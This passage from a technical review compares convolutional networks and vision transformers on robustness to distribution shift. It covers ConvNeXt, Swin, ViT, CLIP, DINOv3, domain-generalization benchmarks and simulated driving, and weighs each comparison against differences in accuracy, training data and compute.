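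Vishniakov and colleagues compared networks on unaltered photographs using ImageNet-X, in which people have labeled ImageNet photographs with features such as an unusual pose, style or texture. For each feature, they divided a network's error rate on photographs with that feature by its overall error rate. Unusual texture gave the highest ratio for every network. The label-trained ViT and ConvNeXt had similar ratios for texture, whereas the ViT's should have been clearly lower if its greater shape bias helped with such photographs. The two networks also had similar average accuracy on shifted test sets.

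## Do modern convolutional networks match transformers when both are trained on large data?

Many early comparisons tested transformers against ResNets, a 2015 design, or trained the two families on different data. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from January 2022, has about the same size, compute and training recipe as the Swin transformer, and both come in versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Most comparisons of such networks on natural shift have found the two families within a few points of each other, and which one leads depends on the test set.

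### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Liu and colleagues began developing ConvNeXt by training ResNet-50 for 300 epochs instead of 90, with AdamW and the augmentation methods common for transformers. They then kept this training recipe fixed and changed the architecture step by step to resemble Swin's. The table gives average accuracy over three runs and compute in billions of operations per image.

| Step | ImageNet accuracy | Compute |
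|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| transformer-style recipe | 78.8% | 4.1 |
| more blocks in the third stage | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| 4×4 patchify stem | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| depth-wise filters | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| 96 channels instead of 64 | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| inverted blocks | 80.6% | 4.6 |
| depth-wise layer first in each block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| 7×7 filters | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6% | 4.2 |
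| one activation per block | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| one normalization per block | 81.4% | 4.2 |
| layer instead of batch normalization | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% | 4.5 |

Some of these steps make sense only in combination. Depth-wise filters nearly halved the compute but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues used the saved compute to add channels, which more than made up the loss. Moving the depth-wise layer to the start of the block also lowered accuracy, but the block has fewer channels there, so larger filters add little compute. Filters larger than 7×7 didn't improve accuracy further. The last step made training fail until they added normalization wherever the grid changes size.

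The new recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained. On a larger network, ResNet-200, the recipe raised accuracy from 78.2% to 81.1%. The full set of steps turned that network into ConvNeXt-B, which reached 83.6%, about the same as Swin-B's 83.5%.

Liu and colleagues also arranged ConvNeXt blocks like a ViT, on a grid that stays the same size throughout the network. At three model sizes, these networks came within 0.2 points of ViTs' accuracy on ImageNet, so convolution could replace attention in that layout with little change in accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test these networks on shifted images.

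Liu and colleagues tested the standard ConvNeXts on shifted images. They had chosen each design step by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, so the shifted tests did not influence the design. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, looked at such tests while designing their Robust-ResNets. The networks below were trained on ImageNet alone. RVT is a transformer that Mao and colleagues designed for robustness. All figures are percentages except mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better.

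| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 62.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 47.2 | 33.8 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| RVT-S | 81.9 | 47.7 | 34.7 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 46.8 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 46.8 |

ConvNeXt beat Swin on every test at both sizes, and its higher ImageNet accuracy explains only a small part of its lead on renditions and sketches. Between the two ConvNeXt sizes, each additional point on ImageNet corresponds to about 2.4 additional points on ImageNet-R. At that rate, ConvNeXt-B's 0.4-point lead over Swin-B on ImageNet would explain about 1 point of its 4.7-point lead on ImageNet-R.

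The RVT results show that this is not a general advantage of convolution. RVT-S did slightly better than ConvNeXt-T on all four shifted tests, despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. RVT-B trailed ConvNeXt-B on the natural tests, but its ImageNet accuracy was also 1.2 points lower. If we interpolate between ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B, a ConvNeXt with the same ImageNet accuracy as RVT-B would score about 48.4% on ImageNet-R, 35.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 27.9% on ImageNet-A. RVT-B scored slightly higher on all three.

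### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

Many researchers expected transformers to pull ahead with more data, because they build in fewer assumptions about images. Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt and Swin both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. These are their results in percent:

| Pretraining | Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
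| none | ConvNeXt-B | 83.73 | 73.69 | 51.72 | 38.27 | 35.79 |
| none | Swin-B | 83.08 | 72.10 | 47.20 | 32.62 | 34.39 |
| ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 | 75.43 | 62.46 | 48.64 | 52.63 |
| ImageNet-21k | Swin-B | 84.71 | 74.74 | 59.63 | 45.07 | 49.72 |
| ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt-L | 86.29 | 76.77 | 64.57 | 50.08 | 58.23 |
| ImageNet-21k | Swin-L | 85.83 | 76.65 | 64.24 | 48.87 | 59.52 |

The rows without pretraining use the image settings recommended for each model, and the other rows use the standard procedure. The difference hardly matters here, since the recommended settings change the pretrained Swin-B's scores by less than 0.4 points.

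Pretraining helped both designs by similar amounts. On ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt-B gained 10.7 points and Swin-B 12.4. On ImageNet-Sketch they gained 10.4 and 12.5, and on ImageNet-A 16.8 and 15.3. Swin-B narrowed the gap on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but ConvNeXt-B stayed ahead on every test. Among the Large models, Swin-L was ahead on ImageNet-A and ConvNeXt-L on the other three, two of them by less than half a point.

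ConvNeXt's remaining lead at equal size comes largely from its higher ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt-B's ImageNet score lies between those of Swin-B and Swin-L, and interpolating between the two suggests that a Swin of equal accuracy would score about 76.1% on ImageNetV2, 63.0% on ImageNet-R, 47.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 56.9% on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt-B is within a point of these estimates on the first three datasets and about 4 points below on ImageNet-A. A line through two models is a crude baseline, and such a Swin would have nearly twice as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt is the better choice at a given size, but it is not more robust than its accuracy predicts.

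Pinto and colleagues also tested versions fine-tuned on 384×384-pixel images. These give the closest match between the two designs, because the paired networks have almost the same size, pretraining data, image size and ordinary accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 86.51 | 77.03 | 64.12 | 50.31 | 63.25 |
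| Swin-B | 87 million | 86.29 | 76.65 | 63.41 | 48.43 | 62.20 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 87.14 | 77.97 | 66.09 | 51.68 | 66.52 |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 87.01 | 77.51 | 66.40 | 50.29 | 67.92 |

Every gap in this table is under 2 points. ConvNeXt leads at both sizes on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and results on the other two tests are split. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so differences this small could be due to chance.

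The two families also had similar calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, in tests by Pinto and colleagues. Among the pretrained Base models, ConvNeXt had the lower error on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, and Swin had the lower error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Swin-L had a lower error than ConvNeXt-L on all four, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On ordinary ImageNet images, both ConvNeXts were clearly better calibrated than the Swins.

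### Equal accuracy, different rankings

Matching ordinary accuracy alone does not settle which network is more robust. Three of the networks that Pinto and colleagues tested have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy and the same pretraining data, but very different designs. These results, in percent, use the image settings recommended for each:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
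|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 million | 84.49 | 74.36 | 54.06 | 41.17 | 58.52 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 84.33 | 74.15 | 61.75 | 46.21 | 46.36 |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 84.81 | 75.07 | 59.81 | 45.43 | 49.88 |

The three models do not clearly differ on ImageNetV2, where their scores are within a point of one another and follow the same order as their ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, both transformers beat the convolutional network by 4 to 8 points. On ImageNet-A, the convolutional network beats both transformers by more than 8 points, even though the test images were selected to fool ResNets.

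Image size probably explains BiT's lead on ImageNet-A. Liu and colleagues list BiT-R152x4 with 480×480 images, which have more than four times as many pixels as the transformers' 224×224 images. With 384×384 images, both transformers overtake it, scoring over 62%. Their ordinary accuracy also rises by about 1.5 points each, so image size may not be the only reason.

BiT also uses by far the most compute of the three. Liu and colleagues list 840.5 billion operations per image for BiT-R152x4 at 480×480 pixels and 15.4 billion for Swin-B at 224×224. BiT needs about 55 times as much compute and 11 times as many parameters as Swin-B to reach the same ordinary accuracy.

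BiT's low scores on drawings and renditions are harder to explain, because larger images hardly changed the ViT's scores on those tests. Convolution itself is an unlikely cause, because ConvNeXt-B, which is also convolutional, scores 8.4 points higher than BiT-R152x4 on ImageNet-R and 7.5 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, despite being only a point more accurate on ordinary images. A researcher who tested BiT as the only convolutional network could easily mistake a weakness of BiT for a weakness of convolutional networks in general.

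### Other comparisons of pretrained networks

Vishniakov and colleagues compared the shape bias of ConvNeXts and plain ViTs, and also tested the Base models on shifted images. They used two pairs, each with a ConvNeXt and a ViT of similar parameter count and compute. One pair was trained on labels, with ImageNet-21k pretraining, and its two networks had equal ordinary accuracy. The other pair was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. In that pair, the ViT scored 67.0% on ImageNet and the ConvNeXt 66.3%.

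The ViT and the ConvNeXt had about the same average accuracy in both pairs. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, the synthetic ImageNet-C and a version of the ordinary validation set with corrected labels, so it does not measure natural shift alone. Accuracy differed more between kinds of training than between the two architectures. Although the caption-trained networks were about 18 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, they did better on renditions and sketches. They did worse on most of the other tests.

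ConvNeXt had a clear advantage over the ViT on PUG-ImageNet, a set of computer-rendered scenes that vary one factor at a time, such as the object's pose, the background or the lighting. It did better on almost every factor in both pairs. But rendered scenes differ from photographs in ways that may favor one network, and ConvNeXt had no comparable lead on the other tests.

A larger comparison also put a ConvNeXt first. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, tested publicly available pretrained networks in more than 1,500 training runs. For shifted classification, they used ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, along with a task that trains on 3D renderings and tests on photographs. To combine results from different tests, they converted each score x to a z-score,

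z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of all networks on that test and σ their standard deviation. ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining had the best average. SwinV2-B, an updated Swin with the same pretraining, came second, and a ViT-B trained on 2 billion captioned images came third.

This ranking does not correct for ordinary accuracy, and the networks differ in training data and method. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the available networks did not allow a precise like-for-like comparison. Their results are more useful for choosing a trained network than for isolating the effect of architecture.

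They also found that transformers depend more on pretraining data. Across all their tasks, the rank correlation between pretraining dataset size and performance was 0.72 for ViTs and 0.33 for convolutional networks. The correlation with parameter count was also higher for ViTs, at 0.58 compared with 0.35. Since they tested almost no networks larger than ConvNeXt-B, they suggest that transformers might outperform convolutional networks at larger scales.

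The difference in correlations may be partly due to which networks were available. The only convolutional networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images were CLIP's ResNets, while the ConvNeXts were trained on at most the 14 million images in ImageNet-21k. An older design with more data could do worse than a newer one with less, which would lower the correlation for convolutional networks even if each design gained as much from data as a ViT. Pinto and colleagues tested the same ConvNeXt and Swin designs with and without pretraining and found a much smaller difference.

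### Training on captioned images

CLIP allows a more direct comparison at a much larger scale. It trains an image network and a text network together, and each turns its input into a vector. Training brings the vector of an image closer to that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. The result can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. One writes a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for each class k, computes its vector t_k, and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image vector v:

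prediction = the k that maximizes v·t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained five ResNets and several ViTs on the same 400 million captioned images and tested them on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. All the zero-shot models had much higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet, and they reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

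CLIP's ResNets gained this robustness too, so it does not require a transformer. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) interprets the earlier results as showing that neither architecture nor model size affected CLIP's robustness. The ViTs' advantage was that they needed about a third as much compute as the ResNets for the same performance on a broad set of classification tasks, so they reached higher accuracy with the same compute.

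This evidence has two weaknesses. Radford and colleagues averaged over the seven shifts, which could hide differences in opposite directions on individual tests. CLIP's ResNets are also convolutional only until the end of the network, where one attention layer combines the features from different positions.

In another experiment, Radford and colleagues kept the image network fixed and changed only the classifier on top, fitting it to ImageNet's labeled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but accuracy on four of the shifted tests fell, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Accuracy improved noticeably only on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Effective robustness therefore went from high to almost none without any change to the network's architecture.

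*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern in two ResNets and three ViTs. For all five designs, the zero-shot CLIP version was the most robust. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet removed some of this robustness, and versions trained only on ImageNet were not robust.

### What makes CLIP robust?

Fang and colleagues considered five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness other than architecture: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with captions. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against the first explanation.

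To test the effect of captions on robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with class labels. The two approaches followed roughly the same trend line on most natural shifts, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. But the best caption-trained version reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks as accurate as CLIP.

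Their next experiment used a different dataset, the 15 million captioned Flickr images in YFCC-15M, and removed most of the language from training. They started with a ViT-B/16 that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on about 1.7 million of the images, using ImageNet class names found in the captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on the full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy.

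Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred prompt combinations and several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet, but neither raised effective robustness in a useful way. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes that captions contribute so little, and argues that earlier comparisons made it hard to separate the effects of dataset size, content, filtering, labels and loss. Both explanations concern training and do not depend on the use of transformers.

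Such training seems to improve robustness only to natural shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed that CLIP models are more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, but found that they were generally no more robust on its other tests, including synthetic shifts. Early results for transformers showed roughly the reverse pattern, with the largest leads on software-made corruptions and the smallest on photographs and artwork.

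### One teacher, two designs

The DINOv3 models all learned from the same teacher. Among them, the Base ViT (86 million parameters) and the Base ConvNeXt (89 million) have almost the same accuracy without distribution shift. With 512×512-pixel images, the ConvNeXt scored 1.5 points higher on ImageNet-R, while the ViT scored 2.8 points higher on ObjectNet. The ViT used 216 billion operations per image and the ConvNeXt used 81 billion, according to *DINOv3*.

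The Large models, where the ViT led by 6 to 10 points, are less evenly matched. The ViT has 300 million parameters to the ConvNeXt's 198 million and needs nearly five times as much compute. ConvNeXt-L is closer in ordinary accuracy to ViT-B, at 89.4% to 89.3%, and beats it by 5.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.1 on ObjectNet. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B but uses about 30% less compute. Which architecture looks more robust therefore depends on whether the models are matched by size or by accuracy.

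The smaller models might have helped settle this, but their published results are unreliable. The table lists identical ImageNet-R and ObjectNet scores for ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S at two image sizes, although the networks differ in size and ordinary accuracy. This is probably a copying error.

Image size also affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to the teacher. ConvNeXts trained on labels get worse on 512×512-pixel images, while the DINOv3 versions improve. At 256×256 pixels, the DINOv3 version of ConvNeXt-B leads the label-trained one by 19.9 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, but by only 2.6 on ObjectNet, which contains objects photographed against unusual backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints.

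Training also makes a large difference among transformers. *DINOv3* compares its ViT-B with two others of the same size, one from its predecessor DINOv2 and one from SigLIP 2, a family trained on captioned images. All three score between 89.0% and 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, DINOv2 scores 68.4%, DINOv3 76.7% and SigLIP 2 80.6%. On ObjectNet, they score 57.3%, 64.1% and 66.9%, respectively. These ranges, 12.2 points on ImageNet-R and 9.6 on ObjectNet, are several times the gap between DINOv3's ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B.

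## Does the answer hold outside ImageNet?

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contain unusual pictures of everyday objects, but a network in use is more likely to be given images from a new hospital, a wildlife camera in a different forest, or a road at night. Transformers beat ResNets on most tests that use images like these. ConvNeXt does better than transformers on some of these tests and worse on others, in one case much worse. Few of the studies also report accuracy on images like those the network was trained on, so it is often unclear whether the better network is more robust or just more accurate in general.

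### Regions, hospitals and wildlife cameras

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including the satellite images and camera-trap photos that Miller and colleagues used. In DomainBed, a related benchmark, researchers train a network on images from several sources, or domains, and test it on one they left out.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, used DomainBed to compare ViT-S/16 with the slightly larger ResNet-50. These are their results in percent, averaged over three runs:

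| Dataset | What changes | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 | ViT's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | style, such as photo to sketch | 85.7 | 86.2 | 0.5 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 77.4 | 79.7 | 2.3 |
| Office-Home | style | 67.5 | 72.2 | 4.7 |
| DomainNet | style | 41.2 | 47.3 | 6.1 |
| SVIRO | car model, in rendered images of back seats | 85.7 | 89.6 | 3.9 |
| FMoW | region, in satellite images | 40.6 | 44.8 | 4.2 |
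| TerraIncognita | location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 42.0 | −5.2 |
| Camelyon | hospital, in tissue images | 93.1 | 91.1 | −2.0 |

The ViT led on six of the eight datasets but trailed on new camera locations and new hospitals. The CNN's 2-point lead on new hospitals is weak evidence in its favor, because Miller and colleagues found that tumor detectors with the same in-distribution accuracy could differ by tens of points at another hospital.

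Li and colleagues describe the two networks as similarly accurate on familiar domains, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They trained both on DomainNet's paintings alone. On other paintings, the ViT scored 69.0% and ResNet-50 62.7%. On the five remaining styles, the averages were 31.4% and 27.0%. The ViT's lead was therefore smaller under shift (4.4 points) than on familiar images (6.3 points), and its higher accuracy on familiar images could explain all of its lead under shift. The lead looks larger under shift in the paper, which averages relative gains and reports improvements of 10.0% on paintings and 38.6% on the other styles. Most of the 38.6% comes from quick doodles, where ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and the ViT 5.0%.

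They also offer a theory of why architecture should matter. Suppose the rule for labeling images consists of n steps, and part i of the network needs Mᵢ training images to learn step i. The alignment value is

n · maxᵢ Mᵢ

and a lower value means that the network suits the rule better. Li and colleagues prove that a network does well under shift if its alignment value for the reliable rule is no larger than the number of training images. It does badly if the same holds for a misleading rule. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training images already cover the kinds of features found in the test images.

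The theorem isn't specific to attention. To apply it, Li and colleagues assume that attention favors shape and convolution favors texture. Tests of shape bias only partly support this assumption. The theory also doesn't explain why the ViT did worse on camera traps. Attention is probably not the reason, because a modified ViT with the same kind of attention did much better. In this version, several "expert" networks replace the small two-layer network in each of two late blocks, and a learned router chooses among them for each patch. It scored 48.5% on TerraIncognita and 93.7% on Camelyon, slightly above ResNet-50 on both.

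Changing the training of ResNet-50 had a similar effect. With SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, ResNet-50 scored 46.5% on DomainNet, less than a percentage point behind the ViT with ordinary training. It scored 50.0% on TerraIncognita.

A larger transformer added little to the lead over ResNet-50. In *Prompt Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (2022), ViT-S/16 beat ResNet-50 by an average of 3.4 points across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, and the much larger ViT-B/16 beat it by 3.8.

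The effect of pretraining can be far larger than these gaps. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split such benchmarks by how well the images fit what a model had learned in pretraining. On Office-Home, a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 88.1% on images that fit well and 57.0% on the rest. A transformer's high average on these benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how well the images fit its pretraining.

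### Modern networks with the same pretraining data

ResNet-50 is an old baseline here too. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) added ConvNeXt in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* and compared networks pretrained only on ImageNet. They chose an optimizer and learning rate for each network, fine-tuned it on realistic photographs, and then tested it on other domains.

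The wildlife task, iWildCam, uses training photos from 243 camera traps and test photos from 48 others. In CUB, a network that learned 200 bird species from photographs has to recognize them in paintings. The last two columns are averages over three and five other styles, respectively. All figures are in percent.

| Network | iWildCam | CUB | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.7 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 30.2 |
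| ConvNeXt-T | 74.0 | 42.5 | 64.7 | 34.6 |
| DeiT-S | 73.4 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 32.2 |
| Swin-T | 74.2 | 52.0 | 67.3 | 33.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 66.9 | 32.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.2 | 43.7 | 68.6 | 36.2 |
| Swin-S | 78.6 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 36.0 |

On photos from new cameras, the three smaller modern networks were within a point of one another, while Swin-S led ConvNeXt-S by 2.4 points. That lead is uncertain even though the test has 42,000 photos, because the photos come from only 48 cameras, and those from the same camera share a background.

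Transformers lead by much more on the bird paintings. DeiT-S and Swin-T beat ConvNeXt-T by 15.5 and 9.5 points, and Swin-S beat ConvNeXt-S by 12.8. These are among the largest leads for transformers over a modern CNN on any natural shift. But Kim and colleagues compare the networks only on the new domains, so the ConvNeXts may have been worse at telling bird species apart even in photographs.

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the gap nearly disappeared. Swin-L scored 73.0% on the bird paintings, and the larger ConvNeXt-XL scored 71.9%. On iWildCam they scored 81.4% and 81.5%, and on the other two datasets they were also within a point of each other. A plain ViT-L did better than both on the bird paintings (76.5%) but worse on iWildCam's new cameras (77.7%), so neither design is consistently better across these shifts.

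The pretraining method also changes the size of the gap. When ViT-S and ResNet-50 were both pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, which doesn't use labels, the ViT led by 7.5 points on new cameras, compared with DeiT-S's lead of 2.7 points over ResNet-50 when both were pretrained with labels.

### From rendered to real images

Rendered images are easy to label, so developers sometimes train networks on them and then use the networks on real photographs. Goldblum and colleagues, whose ranking on ImageNet shifts put ConvNeXt first, also ran two tests of this kind. In VisDA, networks learn 12 classes from 3D renderings and then classify real photographs. In the other, they learn to detect cars in about 10,000 street scenes from a video game (Sim10k) and then detect them in real street scenes (Cityscapes).

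VisDA scores are accuracy in percent. Car-detection scores are average precision, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. "Frozen" means only the detector on top of the pretrained network was trained. The last column shows detection on COCO, where both training and test images are ordinary photographs. COCO scores use a stricter scale, so they are comparable only with one another.

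| Pretraining | Network | VisDA | Cars, fine-tuned | Cars, frozen | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 56.6 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 63.6 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet | SwinV2-B | – | 51.1 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 71.1 | 55.5 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | SwinV2-B | 68.8 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
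| ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt-B | 75.0 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.9 |

ConvNeXt-B had the highest accuracy on VisDA and detected cars best after fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report accuracy on held-out renderings, so we can't calculate effective robustness. For detection, COCO is a rough substitute. With ImageNet pretraining, ConvNeXt-B was slightly worse than SwinV2-B on COCO but 4.4 points better at detecting cars after fine-tuning. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the two were equal on COCO, but ConvNeXt-B was better at detecting cars by 1.4 points when fine-tuned and 3.7 points when frozen. General detection ability therefore doesn't seem to explain its lead on cars, although COCO differs from street scenes in many ways.

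The plain ViT beat both ResNets on VisDA but was clearly worse at detecting cars, even though it outscored them on COCO. One reason may be the small training set. Starting from random weights, ViT-B scored 10.3 on the car test, compared with 30.6 for ResNet-50. Goldblum and colleagues also say that plain ViTs need specially tailored training to detect objects well. To keep the comparison fair, they left out some of the known adjustments.

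Fine-tuning on game images helped the ViT but hurt ResNet-50, whose score fell from 52.4 to 46.5. When the networks were frozen, the ResNets did as well as a ConvNeXt with the same pretraining. ConvNeXt's advantage over older CNNs appeared only when all layers were trained on the game images.

Pretraining also made a large difference on VisDA. ViT-Bs ranged from 46.1% with CLIP pretraining to 65.6% with pretraining on ImageNet-21k labels. That 19.5-point spread is wider than the 7.5-point gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet pretraining. CLIP's low score is surprising given its robustness on ImageNet shifts. The learning rate may explain it, since Goldblum and colleagues trained on VisDA with a learning rate ten times higher than the one that worked best for CLIP on ImageNet.

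### Driving in unfamiliar conditions

The strongest recent result in favor of transformers comes from simulated driving. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to steer a car using camera images in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. The training drives were all on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars as the only traffic. They then changed at most three of five factors: the scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the road had cars or animals on it. A run succeeded if the car completed 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, without an error that ended the run.

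Averaged over the changed conditions, the ViT succeeded in 57.2% of runs, the CNN in 40.4% and a simple fully connected network in 36.9%. None of the three used pretrained features. This table shows success rates in percent by the number of changed factors:

| Network | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, one frame | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| CNN, one frame | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
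| ViT, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| CNN with recurrent layers, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| ViT on BLIP-2 features, one frame | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

The single-frame ViT and CNN both scored 100% in familiar conditions, but one may still have been the better driver in ways that such short runs couldn't reveal. A trend line can't correct for this, since a score of 100% has no finite logit. The 16-frame versions avoid the problem because they failed often even in familiar conditions. The 16-frame ViT led the CNN by 2.0 points in familiar conditions and by an average of 2.2 points under shift (49.2% to 47.0%), so its lead under shift was no larger than ordinary performance would suggest.

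The single-frame networks had the same training data, schedule, learning rate and test routes. Mallak and Maalouf describe the CNN as the same size as the ViT but give no parameter counts, and the ViT took about 2.4 times as long per decision. The shared learning rate may also have suited one network better. The CNN may have been handicapped by averaging its features over the whole image before choosing a steering angle, which can discard information about where the road's edges are. The amount of driving data is unlikely to explain the gap, because a ViT trained on 5 recorded drives still succeeded in 52.4% of runs, more than the CNN trained on 14.

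Pretrained features improved robustness more than switching from the CNN to the ViT did. Under changed conditions, ViTs given features from the large pretrained models DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 succeeded in 84.0%, 86.4% and 88.5% of runs, respectively. Mallak and Maalouf did not test a CNN with these features. BLIP-2 performed best but was too slow for practical driving, taking over two seconds per decision.

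### Infrared images of tissue

For some scientific images, the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network seems to matter little. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch to find tumors in infrared images of prostate tissue from 14 patients, and tested them on patients left out of training. The convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt averaged 76.4% and 78.9% accuracy, and the transformer Swin v2 averaged 77.3%. These differences are well within the margins of error, which were at least 5 points either way. All the patients came from one clinic, so this is a milder shift than a move to a new hospital.

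The type of image mattered more than the choice of network. ResNet-50 reached 83.9% on ordinary color images of the same tissue after staining. Oh and colleagues found that the network made little use of spatial structure in the infrared images. When they averaged each image into a single set of ten infrared readings and retrained the network, its accuracy fell by less than half a point. Neither attention nor convolution can help much if the network doesn't use the arrangement of the tissue.
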